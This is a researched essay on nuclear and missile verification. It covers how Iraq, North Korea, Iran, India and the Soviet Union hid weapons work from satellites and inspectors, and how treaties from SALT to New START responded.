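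The hunt may still have slowed the launches. Iraq fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week (33 in total) and averaged 1.5 a day over the remaining 36 days, although the rate partly recovered near the end. A declassified American study held by the National Security Archive treats the launch rate as a better measure than kills, because Iraqi crews could quickly remove or hide a damaged launcher. Fewer launches are a success for a commander under missile attack, but they give an inspector little evidence that a state no longer owns any launchers.

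After the war, Iraq declared 19 mobile launchers. UN inspectors destroyed ten and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. But American estimates before the war had reached the mid-thirties, and in December 1992 Robert Gates, the head of the CIA, said that Iraq still had launchers it had not declared. The inspectors could count the launchers Iraq showed them, but they could not tell from that count whether Gates was right or the earlier estimates had been too high.

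Mobility also has drawbacks for the state that relies on it. Iraqi crews needed support vehicles, hiding places and launch points surveyed in advance. They seem to have received orders by landline or courier, which helps explain why they fired from places near major roads. Few kinds of weapons work can be done on a truck. A launcher needs only minutes to fire, whereas an enrichment plant has to run for months with a steady supply of power. The United States later alleged, wrongly, that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. Materials are easier to move than plants, and once the bombing began, Iraq took nuclear fuel and important machinery out of installations such as Al Tuwaitha and left them in nearby fields.

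### What tunnelling reveals

A state can build a plant underground if it cannot make it mobile, but the digging is conspicuous. To dig a tunnel 5 metres wide, 5 metres high and 1 kilometre long, builders must remove 25,000 cubic metres of solid rock. Rock takes up roughly half as much space again once broken, so they have to dispose of nearly 40,000 cubic metres of spoil, or almost 4,000 truckloads of 10 cubic metres each. Satellites can photograph the spoil heap as it grows, and analysts can use its volume to estimate the size of the underground space.

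Builders of an underground site also need roads, a power supply, ventilation, and entrances for people and machinery. They can hide some of the evidence by covering the excavated rock, or by digging beside a mine that already has heaps of it. But they cannot do without entrances, and a site with only a few is easier to watch than a factory with gates on every side.

A finished tunnel reveals much less. Satellites cannot see the layout of the rooms or the equipment in them, and rock absorbs much of the heat and sound. The visible signs of a weapons plant are mostly traffic, power lines and air vents, which a military store or command post would also have. Underground space is expensive and hard to enlarge, so a state has to decide early how much it will need.

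### Kumchang-ri

In 1998 US intelligence agencies suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, was meant for nuclear work. A secret reactor there would have violated the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium program. The site had dams and a substation above ground, and a reactor needs both water and a power connection. FAS records the argument that a water-storage dam proved the work was nuclear, but dams and substations have many other uses.

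North Korea said at first that it stored food there, and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. In March 1999, after months of talks, it agreed to a visit without the payment. A US team of 14 arrived in May and spent most of three days at the site. According to the US government's report on the visit, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex and chose its own route through them. It found a large set of tunnels, almost all bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that the site did not, "at present", violate the agreement.

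North Korea had months of warning, so it could have cleaned the site, as Iran later did at other sites. But a finished reactor hall is hard to turn back into bare rock, and the visitors saw no evidence that their hosts were concealing any part of the complex. A second team found the site unchanged and still empty a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The suspicion that it held a working or nearly finished nuclear plant was wrong. Neither visit could show what North Korea had originally meant to put there, and critics pointed out that the country could convert the tunnels later.

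The cost of the visit depends on which food aid is counted as payment for it. North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about as much as the cash it had first demanded, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organization. North Korea was suffering from a famine, so it might have received some of that food anyway. Washington insisted that its food aid was strictly humanitarian, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. The aid project that Washington announced after the access deal was smaller, consisting of seed potatoes and 100,000 metric tons of food for labourers, according to *Foreign Assistance* (2000), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

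State Department spokesman James Rubin argued that the visits also served as a deterrent, because North Korea knew the Americans would be back. This was reasonable for Kumchang-ri, but it did not apply to other tunnels that nobody had arranged to visit.

### Fordow

In Iran, suspicion of a tunnel proved correct. On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had written to the IAEA about a new plant four days earlier, apparently because it knew that Western governments had found it. Outside estimates usually put its halls 80 to 90 metres underground. Iran said it had built there to protect its enrichment work from attack. That was plausible given Israeli and American threats, but it did not explain why Iran had kept the plant secret from the IAEA.

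Commercial satellite images that the IAEA later obtained showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, although Iran said it had decided only in 2007 to put an enrichment plant there. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. Judging by the tunnels alone, it could have been a military store. An enrichment plant would not have needed a conspicuous power supply either, because its centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, use far less electricity than the electromagnets at Tarmiya.

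Iran had designed the Fordow plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, and that number was evidence of the plant's purpose. Specialists measure enrichment in separative work units. Each of Iran's early centrifuges did at most about one unit a year, so the whole plant could do about 3,000. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 units a year, while enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. Fordow was therefore much too small to fuel a power station, but it could have produced enough uranium for a bomb in about two years, or much sooner if Iran fed it uranium that another plant had already partly enriched.

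When IAEA inspectors entered Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in October 2009, construction was at an advanced stage but there were no centrifuges inside yet. The plant had been revealed before it could enrich any uranium, and regular inspections followed. Its depth had not kept it secret but still protected it from most bombs. When the United States attacked Fordow in June 2025, it used 13.6-tonne bombs designed for deeply buried targets.

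### Isfahan

Israel and the United States also bombed two other Iranian nuclear centres that month, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had stopped allowing the IAEA's expanded inspections in 2021, but inspectors still visited its declared facilities almost daily until the attack. The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, all of which could fit on a single truck. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one weapon, so Iran would have enough for ten if it enriched the stock further.

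The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating, but a tunnel complex at Isfahan seems to have survived. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60 percent there, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). The agency had also seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in satellite images. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the complex. A second war had begun on 28 February, and by the time Grossi spoke, strikes had again hit Iranian nuclear facilities.

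Nobody outside Iran has been able to check that belief. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of inspections that told it where the uranium was. New inspections could restore some of that knowledge, but Iran has not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the three months before the IAEA board met in November 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

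Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said that month that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for failing to comply with its obligations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) describes the agency's November report, which proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections. The agency also wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work. It lacked the evidence to settle the question, and Iran denies seeking a bomb. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

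Diplomats think the tunnels also contain an enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant, its fourth, at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The Americans learned that the tunnels at Kumchang-ri were empty by walking through them. The IAEA can photograph the entrance at Isfahan and count the vehicles, but this doesn't show whether the tunnels hold a working plant, an unfinished hall or only a store of uranium.

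## Hiding from satellites

At Isfahan the IAEA has to rely largely on photographs of the tunnel entrances. States can also hide above-ground work from satellites if they know when the satellites pass over and what analysts look for.

### What a satellite pass shows

A photographic satellite in low orbit circles the earth in about 90 minutes. The earth turns 22.5 degrees in that time, or about 2,500 kilometres at the equator, so each orbit crosses a different strip of ground, and the satellite may come within range of a given site only once or twice a day. The point directly beneath the satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so a camera that can take useful pictures from up to 500 kilometres before or beyond a site has less than two and a half minutes to photograph it on each pass.

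Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail a picture can show. At two-metre resolution, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills about four pixels in a row, so an analyst can see that something is there but not what kind of truck it is. The public could get such pictures by 1998, when the Federation of American Scientists' *June 1998 Intelligence News* (1998) carried a Reuters story about a website offering two-metre images "once considered spy quality". Spy satellites show finer detail, but governments keep their exact resolution secret. Tucker gives this secrecy as the reason UNSCOM's analysts could not keep American satellite photographs.

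A series of satellite pictures is more useful than a single one, because it shows which vehicles have moved and where somebody has dug. Analysts also compare a site with others whose purpose they know. Small landmarks in a photograph taken from the ground can help them find the same place from above. For one Indian test area, the Federation of American Scientists picked out patches of vegetation and a curving path with sharp edges.

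Satellites pass over on a predictable timetable, so a state can stop work when one is due. Agencies also cannot watch every place or study every picture, so some work may go unnoticed. If the state knows what analysts expect a weapons site to look like, it can leave those features out. An aircraft such as the U-2, which photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, can arrive at unpredictable times, but the other side may shoot it down.

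### What India learned in 1995

In late 1995 US satellites found signs that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Thar Desert, where it had exploded its only nuclear device in 1974. In a collection of declassified e-mails edited by Burr (2013), American arms control officials tried to interpret the images. On 12 December they discussed cables that somebody had rearranged, possibly to connect measuring instruments to a bomb. A day later a thick cable seemed to have become two thinner ones. By 15 December they thought that the latest change might come only from the camera angle, and that the picture was "as clear as mud". They also could not tell whether a truck with a dish provided satellite television for the workers or an encrypted communications link.

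The US ambassador to India, Frank Wisner, showed satellite imagery to A. N. Varma, the Indian prime minister's principal secretary, and warned him against a nuclear test. Varma asked to keep the imagery for scientists to examine, but Wisner refused, according to Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey*.

No test followed, but the protest may not have been the only reason. Clark (2021) writes in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that India agreed to suspend its preparations. According to Burr, Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had authorized the preparations but was not going to go through with a test. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without letting them test.

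Clark argues that the meeting taught India which features of a picture American analysts used to recognise test preparations. Wisner had kept the photographs, but Varma had seen them. Any government that confronts a suspected cheat with its evidence risks revealing its methods, but if it stays silent, it may lose the chance to prevent the cheating. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who later reviewed the episode, thought the Americans had been right to speak because using the intelligence had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996.

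### Pokhran, 1998

The Hindu nationalist BJP promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, and it took office in March 1998 under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. In April, Vajpayee asked his scientists how long they would need to conduct a test, and they said 30 days, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*.

India could move quickly because the heaviest digging was long finished. Suman, a retired Indian general, writes in *Two 600 feet deep shafts, dug in 1981-82 by 113 Engineer Regiment* that army engineers had sunk the two deep shafts some 16 years earlier and other regiments had maintained them since. By using the old shafts, India avoided the fresh spoil heaps that make new underground work conspicuous.

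The engineers did much of the remaining work at night. At dawn they returned heavy equipment to the same parking places, so that pictures from successive days would look alike. They shaped piles of sand to match the nearby dunes and replanted desert vegetation over buried cables. They also hung camouflage netting over a shaft, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests could have been a mistake. If it was one of the old shafts, it had presumably been uncovered for almost two decades, and its disappearance could have alerted an analyst.

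The engineers would have lost little time by stopping work when satellites passed overhead. The Associated Press (1998) reported that the United States had two KH-11 photographic satellites and two Lacrosse satellites, whose radar can image the ground through clouds. If each satellite made two useful passes a day and the engineers stopped for 15 minutes each time, they would have lost two hours a day.

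India also hid the people involved. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, saying they were going to a conference, and wore army fatigues at the range to look like maintenance troops. Engineers used code words on the radio, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". The daughter of R. Chidambaram, the head of India's atomic energy commission, was getting married on 27 April. His absence from the wedding would have attracted attention, so the planners did not try to hold the tests before then.

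Most ministers, including the defence minister, did not know about the plan. The US State Department complained afterwards that in 20 recent high-level contacts, Indian officials had denied any immediate plan to test. Some of those officials may have believed what they said, as some of Biopreparat's scientists did when they described their work as defensive.

Two other parts of the story are less certain. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told lawmakers that India had chosen a season of sandstorms, which would blind the KH-11s and cover tyre tracks. But according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's chronology, the date was 11 May because that was the earliest practical day after the 30 days of preparation and a foreign trip by India's president. Clark also describes a decoy at Chandipur, a missile range more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. Geospatial World likewise writes that India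 took more equipment there than it needed for a small anti-aircraft missile, so that the preparations looked like those for a much larger missile and drew the satellites away from Pokhran. Jeremiah said he would not give the report of a decoy much credence.

On 11 May India fired three nuclear devices at once. Seismic stations abroad recorded the shock, and Vajpayee announced the tests the same day. India needed to hide only the preparations, because it wanted the world to know about the explosions. Two days later it fired two much smaller devices, which Burr says did not register on seismic systems outside India.

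In *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998), a news report, one person asks what the satellites' failure meant for verifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. India had not signed the treaty, so the tests did not violate it. Test-ban monitoring also relies mainly on seismometers, which easily detected the explosions of 11 May. The tests of 13 May are a harder case for seismometers, although nobody outside India could confirm their size. India claimed yields of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests that each may have been below 0.1 kilotons.

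### The Jeremiah review

"We did not get it right. Period," Tenet (1998) said in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*. He had asked Jeremiah to find out why. Jeremiah's full report is still secret, but he described its main conclusions at a press conference. He criticized both the collection of intelligence and the assumptions of the people who read it.

*U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) says that US agencies had looked at Pokhran regularly but not constantly. They also collected far more pictures than they could study. Jeremiah said there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor" that nobody had seen. Only one analyst regularly covered the Indian site.

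Accounts of the last few hours differ. The Associated Press reported that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert late on Sunday night, Washington time, when the first clear signs appeared. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says that an analyst noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the explosions and was waiting for someone to review his findings. In either case, diplomats would have had almost no time to act on a warning.

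There had been earlier signs too. Jeremiah had ten analysts review the old material for about five days, and they could piece together evidence that something was going on. But they knew that a test had followed, while the analyst who covered the site in real time had seen similar activity there for years without a test.

Jeremiah also blamed a mindset that intelligence officers and policymakers shared. They assumed that the BJP would disregard its manifesto, as Western politicians often do, and they could not see why India would test a weapon and lose economic benefits. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson 2006) describes a CIA paper of 13 April 1998 that suggested no change in India's nuclear policy was imminent. Some American experts also doubted that India was technically ready. These beliefs also affected collection, because an agency that does not expect a test has little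 reason to assign more satellites or analysts to the test site.

Neither problem was new. In 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that India could prepare an underground test without detection, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. India did so in 1974. An official review blamed the failure to detect the preparations on the subject's low priority and poor communication between agencies. Richelson calls the 1974 and 1998 assessments "strikingly similar".

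When asked how much of the 1998 surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian secrecy, Jeremiah answered, "About equal." He also doubted that a warning would have prevented the tests, because he did not think anyone could have talked Vajpayee's government out of them.

### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

India removed the signs that it knew analysts were looking for. Iraq had an easier task at Tarmiya, because few analysts knew the enrichment method it used there. The United States had used that method to make bomb material in the Second World War, then switched to cheaper ones. But Iraq could not freely buy modern enrichment equipment, so it made sense to use an old, wasteful method whose equipment it could largely build itself.

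The underground cable that powered the plant ran at 30 kilovolts, according to FAS. At that voltage, carrying the substation's full 150 megawatts would take about 2,900 amperes, so Iraq would probably have needed several cables side by side. Because the power line was buried, there were no pylons for an analyst to follow from the substation to the plant. The trench would still have been visible while it was open, and a large substation in the desert was odd when nothing nearby obviously used its power. But an analyst would have needed a reason to study the area to notice either.

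Iraq copied the design of Tarmiya's buildings for the second plant, at Ash Sharqat. This saved design work but carried a risk, because anyone who recognised one plant could use its layout to recognise the other. Before the war the copying did Iraq no harm, because nobody had identified either site. Analysts can use a matching layout to identify a second site only once they know what the first is for.

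### Soviet concealment and the SALT treaties

In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which froze the number of missile launchers. Both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and from using "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification by those means.

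Neither rule banned all secrecy. The SALT text said the concealment rule would not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". American critics complained that the Soviet Union was covering submarines at its shipyards, but the text allowed a shipyard that had always worked under cover to continue doing so, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the practice was new.

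The two governments took such complaints to a joint body called the Standing Consultative Commission. In 1977 the United States objected to a large net over a missile launcher at a Soviet test range. The Soviet Union denied breaking any rule but removed the net. The Soviets also complained about the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction. The United States said the shelters were for protection from the weather, but made them smaller. Both complaints led to changes that made the launchers easier to see, although neither proved a violation.

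The dispute over telemetry was more serious. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a test missile sends to the ground by radio, and each side listened to the other's. An onboard instrument measures the acceleration a that the engine produces. If listeners can also work out the engine's thrust F, they can calculate the missile's mass from m = F/a. By tracking its mass as it burns fuel and drops its stages, they can estimate how heavy a payload it can carry.

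The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where this would impede verification, but it did not list the measurements that verification required. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule by encrypting much of the data from its missile tests. Soviet officials replied that they were sending enough unencrypted data, and asked which measurements the Americans were missing. The United States would not say, because the answer would have revealed what it could intercept and how it used the data. Wisner faced a similar choice in Delhi and showed his evidence.

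The encryption also made it harder to settle an American accusation that the Soviet SS-25 was a prohibited new missile. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance by the time it began testing the SS-25. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13. A modernised missile could differ from the original by no more than 5 percent in certain measurements, including the payload it could carry. The United States said the SS-25 exceeded this limit. The Soviet Union disputed the American figure for the SS-13, and outsiders had no good way to tell which side was right.

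The treaty's legal status was also unclear, because the US Senate never approved it. Both governments had said they would respect its limits, so when the United States objected to Soviet encryption, it accused the Soviet Union of breaking a political commitment. The accusation may well have been justified, but the two sides never agreed on whether it was.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction in Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The negotiators wanted to stop either side from building large radars inland, where they could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometres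 of Soviet territory.

The Soviet Union could not hide a structure of that size, so it falsely claimed that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American analysts found that the radar had the same design as Soviet early-warning radars. Its position and angle were poorly suited to tracking satellites, but it filled a gap in the Soviet Union's early warning of missiles fired from the north Pacific.

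The Reagan administration called the radar an almost certain violation in January 1984 and a definite one a year later. In September 1987 the Soviet government let US congressmen walk round the site, where they found a building years from completion. Soviet leaders halted construction soon afterwards, and in September 1989 they agreed to demolish the radar without conditions. The following month Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told his country's parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

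This admission makes Krasnoyarsk the clearest proven violation in the disputes over these treaties. Later Soviet accounts suggest that the motive was largely to save money, since building at a legal site in the far north would have cost much more. The case also shows that even a huge building can go unnoticed in satellite images for a time. Construction had apparently been going on for several years before analysts noticed it, in a part of Siberia where they did not expect a warning radar.

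The Soviet Union made a similar charge against the United States, which was replacing its old early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain with powerful new ones. The United States argued that the treaty allowed it to modernise radars that existed in 1972. The Soviet Union replied that these were new radars outside American territory. The United States never admitted a violation, whereas the Soviet Union did over Krasnoyarsk.

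### How later treaties responded

Later treaties required each side to help the other monitor its weapons. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspectors to visit missile bases. It also let the United States request, up to six times a year, a display at a Soviet base for SS-25 missiles, whose first stage resembled that of a banned missile. Within six hours of a request, the crews had to open the roofs of the launchers' garages and move the launchers into the open, where satellites could photograph them.

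Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, either side could ask up to seven times a year for a display of the mobile launchers or heavy bombers at a particular base, and the other had to arrange it within 12 hours. A state can still predict when a satellite will pass, but under such a rule it cannot choose which day its launchers will be on view.

START also dealt with the telemetry dispute. With narrow exceptions, it banned encryption and required each side to broadcast all the measurements from its missile tests. After each test, the side that conducted it had to hand over the recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Because the rule covered nearly everything, neither government had to reveal which measurements its analysts relied on.

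Inspectors could check what satellites could not photograph, such as the number of warheads on a missile. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and kept the rules against interference and concealment. It was less strict about telemetry. Each side shared data on at most five tests a year, and the treaty dropped the general ban on encryption.

Russia and the United States carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, after which the United States also stopped sharing data. The treaty had lost most of its verification system well before it expired on 5 February 2026.

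The expiry of New START ended the last US-Russian treaty rules protecting satellites that monitor long-range nuclear forces. A 1974 treaty on the size of underground nuclear tests contains a similar clause, but only for monitoring those tests. A separate 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches but includes no inspections. Both countries can still count missile silos, submarines and bombers using satellites and listening stations, but neither has inspectors who can look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads.

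## Moving weapons in secret: the Soviet missiles in Cuba

Spy planes and satellites can photograph a missile at its base, but its owner has to move it there first. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles and more than 40,000 troops to Cuba, 145 kilometres from the United States. American intelligence watched the ships for weeks without discovering that some carried missiles able to reach Washington.

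### Maskirovka

Soviet officers had a doctrine for such operations, called maskirovka. It combined hiding real forces, simulating forces that did not exist, making feints to draw attention elsewhere, and spreading disinformation. It included diplomats' false assurances as well as the camouflage nets soldiers threw over trucks. Hansen writes in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that the aim was to mislead an opponent about the nature, scope and timing of an operation, and that professors of military science studied maskirovka as a subject in its own right.

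Soviet planners used all of these methods in Cuba. They also deceived most of their own people, because a soldier who didn't know where he was going could not reveal the destination.

### The cover stories

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided to send the missiles in the spring of 1962. At first only five officers worked on the plan. They used no typists, and a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal. From May to October officials carried every message about the deployment by hand and did not trust even coded radio. That November Richard Lehman, a CIA officer, reviewed his agency's performance in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman 1962). He could find only one early clue, a personal message of 11 April to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at a Soviet missile test range. Analysts had thought it too slight to report.

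The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of Siberia. They told the troops only that the destination was cold, and told missile engineers that they were taking missiles to an Arctic island. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined coats. One general in Cuba later asked why he had been sent with winter clothing, and a colleague from the General Staff explained that tropical kit would have revealed the destination.

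The Soviets disguised the operation from outsiders as farm aid. Their first delegation reached Havana on 29 May posing as agricultural experts, with the commander of the Soviet missile forces travelling as "Engineer Petrov". In July, 67 military specialists arrived under job titles such as "irrigation specialists" and "machine operators". They knew nothing about these jobs and had to learn the basics from the few real experts travelling with them, so more than a few questions would have exposed them.

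Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, landed in Cuba on 12 July to look for launch sites. In *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division*, Statsenko (1962) says his men posed as agricultural specialists, while those measuring the land claimed to be geologists. They often wore Cuban uniforms. By the end of this work, only 15 people on the Cuban side knew its purpose.

### Across the Atlantic

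The ships loaded at eight ports, on the Baltic and Black Seas and at Murmansk. Guards kept the troops inside nearby barracks, without letters or telephone calls, until they sailed. Each captain received a sealed envelope containing a second one, which he could open only at a certain point in the Atlantic. The second envelope contained orders to sail to a Cuban port.

Crews stored weapons below deck where they could and put tractors, harvesters and ordinary trucks on deck. They boarded up some of the military equipment on deck to look like part of the ship, and put metal sheets around crated missiles to hide them from infrared cameras. The troops stayed below during the day, under hatches covered with tarpaulin, in temperatures that reached 49°C. Small groups could come up for a few minutes at night. Most voyages lasted 18 to 20 days.

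The ships' papers were false as well. Captains declared less cargo than they carried, gave Odessa as their port of departure when they had loaded elsewhere, and often named Guinea as their destination. This part of the deception worked badly, because the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, noticed the false declarations. CIA analysts also recognized the pattern of shipping from Soviet arms deliveries to other countries, though this operation was much larger. By 27 September they had counted over 100 voyages since mid-July, about 85 of which had probably carried military equipment.

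The Americans therefore knew that Cuba was receiving a great many weapons, but not that these included ballistic missiles. Some wondered whether the *Poltava* was carrying them, because it had unusually large hatches and the Soviet Union tended to use such ships for ballistic missiles. The *Poltava* delivered eight missiles in mid-September.

In port, crews unloaded missiles only at night, with the ship and harbour blacked out. Soldiers guarded the approaches, and at Mariel, west of Havana, workers built a wall around the dock. Convoys left between midnight and five in the morning. The Soviet troops wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in memorised Spanish. An hour or more before each missile convoy left, a column of heavy Cuban vehicles took a different route as a decoy. Cuban forces also staged road accidents and held exercises to explain the activity.

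Moscow supported these measures with private assurances. On 4 September its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, that the Soviet Union would put no surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin later said that his government had not told him about the missiles. On 17 October, when the Americans already had photographs of them, a Soviet officer brought Robert Kennedy the same promise from Khrushchev.

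### What the Americans counted

Soviet sources show how much American intelligence missed. In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified files on the operation, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. In the table, the missile figures come from Statsenko and the personnel total from Hansen.

| | US intelligence in 1962 | Soviet sources |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel in Cuba | About 4,200 (18 September); roughly 10,000 (late October) | About 41,900 (late October) |
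| Medium-range missiles | None identified before 15 October | 42, including 6 for training |
| Warheads for these missiles | Never located | 36 |

The September estimate of personnel is not directly comparable with the Soviet total, because many troops had yet to arrive. But in late October the analysts were still underestimating the total by a factor of four. They seem to have based their early estimates largely on the capacity of passenger ships, a method that would have missed the men in the holds of freighters.

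The original plan was to send 50,874 people. Of the 35 ships assigned to Statsenko's division, 24 had unloaded by 22 October, when the United States announced a naval blockade. The regiments assigned a second, longer-range type of missile never received any.

### The September estimate

On 19 September the US intelligence agencies concluded in a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base offensive missiles in Cuba. They thought that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. Air defences and coastal weapons would help with that, but offensive missiles might provoke an attack. The missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but the agencies thought a submarine base was more likely. As far as they knew, the Soviet Union had never stationed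 such missiles outside its own territory, even in Eastern Europe.

The argument depended on how Soviet leaders judged the risk. The analysts recognised that these leaders might find the missiles attractive "if they could get away with it", but assumed they would expect a dangerous American reaction. Khrushchev planned to reveal the deployment in November, when he expected the missiles to be in place and the United States to have fewer ways to respond. The analysts gave too little weight to the possibility that a successful deception would make the plan less risky for him.

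Lehman called the analysts' judgment of Soviet risk-taking "gravely in error", but he noted that no eyewitness report of the missiles in Cuba had reached Washington by 19 September. He criticised the analysts more for overlooking what they did know, which was that shipments were arriving much faster than in earlier Soviet aid programs and that Soviet crews were probably operating the new weapons. A month earlier, Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols for Indonesia during its dispute with the Netherlands, an American ally. Sherman Kent, who headed the board that wrote the estimate, defended its reasoning in 1964. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) draws a different lesson from the case, that analysts can know about mental traps and still fall into them.

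John McCone, the head of the CIA, was on his honeymoon in France and disagreed with the estimate. U-2 spy planes had found Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba on 29 August. In a cable of 10 September, McCone said he found it hard to explain such costly defences unless they were there to hide something, such as medium-range missiles.

He was right about the missiles but apparently wrong about the purpose of the SA-2s. Holland (2005) writes in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that the Soviet Union sent them to protect the launch sites from bombing, not to stop reconnaissance. Statsenko complained that the air defence units had been ready since 1 October but could not turn on their radars until the 26th. They shot down a U-2 the next day.

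### Five weeks without a flight over western Cuba

The SA-2s in Cuba affected American reconnaissance before anyone fired them. An SA-2 had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960, causing a diplomatic crisis. On 30 August 1962 another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and about nine days later China shot one down. At a White House meeting on 10 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that losing a U-2 over Cuba would cause an uproar at home and abroad.

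Officials replaced a planned long flight with four shorter ones. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross parts of the island where nobody had found SA-2s. The CIA normally flew only when it expected less than 25 percent cloud cover, so the weather delayed the last of them until 7 October. Even without the delay, none of the four flights would have photographed the missile sites in western Cuba.

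Lehman thought a camera could have photographed the first missile equipment near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, from about 17 September. The restrictions and the weather therefore delayed the discovery by up to four weeks. The historian Raymond Garthoff argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would have changed nothing. Holland replied that finding them a week or so later could have been disastrous, because some might have been ready to fire. Statsenko's dates support Holland. Statsenko's first regiment was ready on 20 October, five days after photo-interpreters identified the missiles, although its warheads were still hundreds of kilometres away.

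### How the Americans chose San Cristóbal

People in Cuba had seen the missiles on the road, but the CIA had good reason to doubt their accounts. Before 1962 it had received 211 reports of missiles or related activity there, and all were false or mistaken. After the SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles arrived, many witnesses saw real missiles but could not tell one kind from another.

Cuban intelligence may have deliberately added to the confusion. A former Cuban officer said it leaked accurate reports of the missiles through exile groups that the CIA distrusted. He said it also held back some 17,000 letters mentioning Soviet troops and missiles, then released them in late September, expecting the Americans to ignore them. He considered the strategy highly effective. Hansen repeats his account but cautions that no other former Cuban intelligence officer had published one. The CIA might have dismissed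 the letters anyway after so many false reports.

Analysts took some reports seriously. One refugee described long, canvas-covered objects he had seen in a convoy in Havana on 12 September, and his details matched the Soviet SS-4 missile. Another had seen a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on the 17th, and an agent reported secret work in the hills nearby. At the beginning of October, analysts marked out a four-sided area around San Cristóbal and asked for photographs of it.

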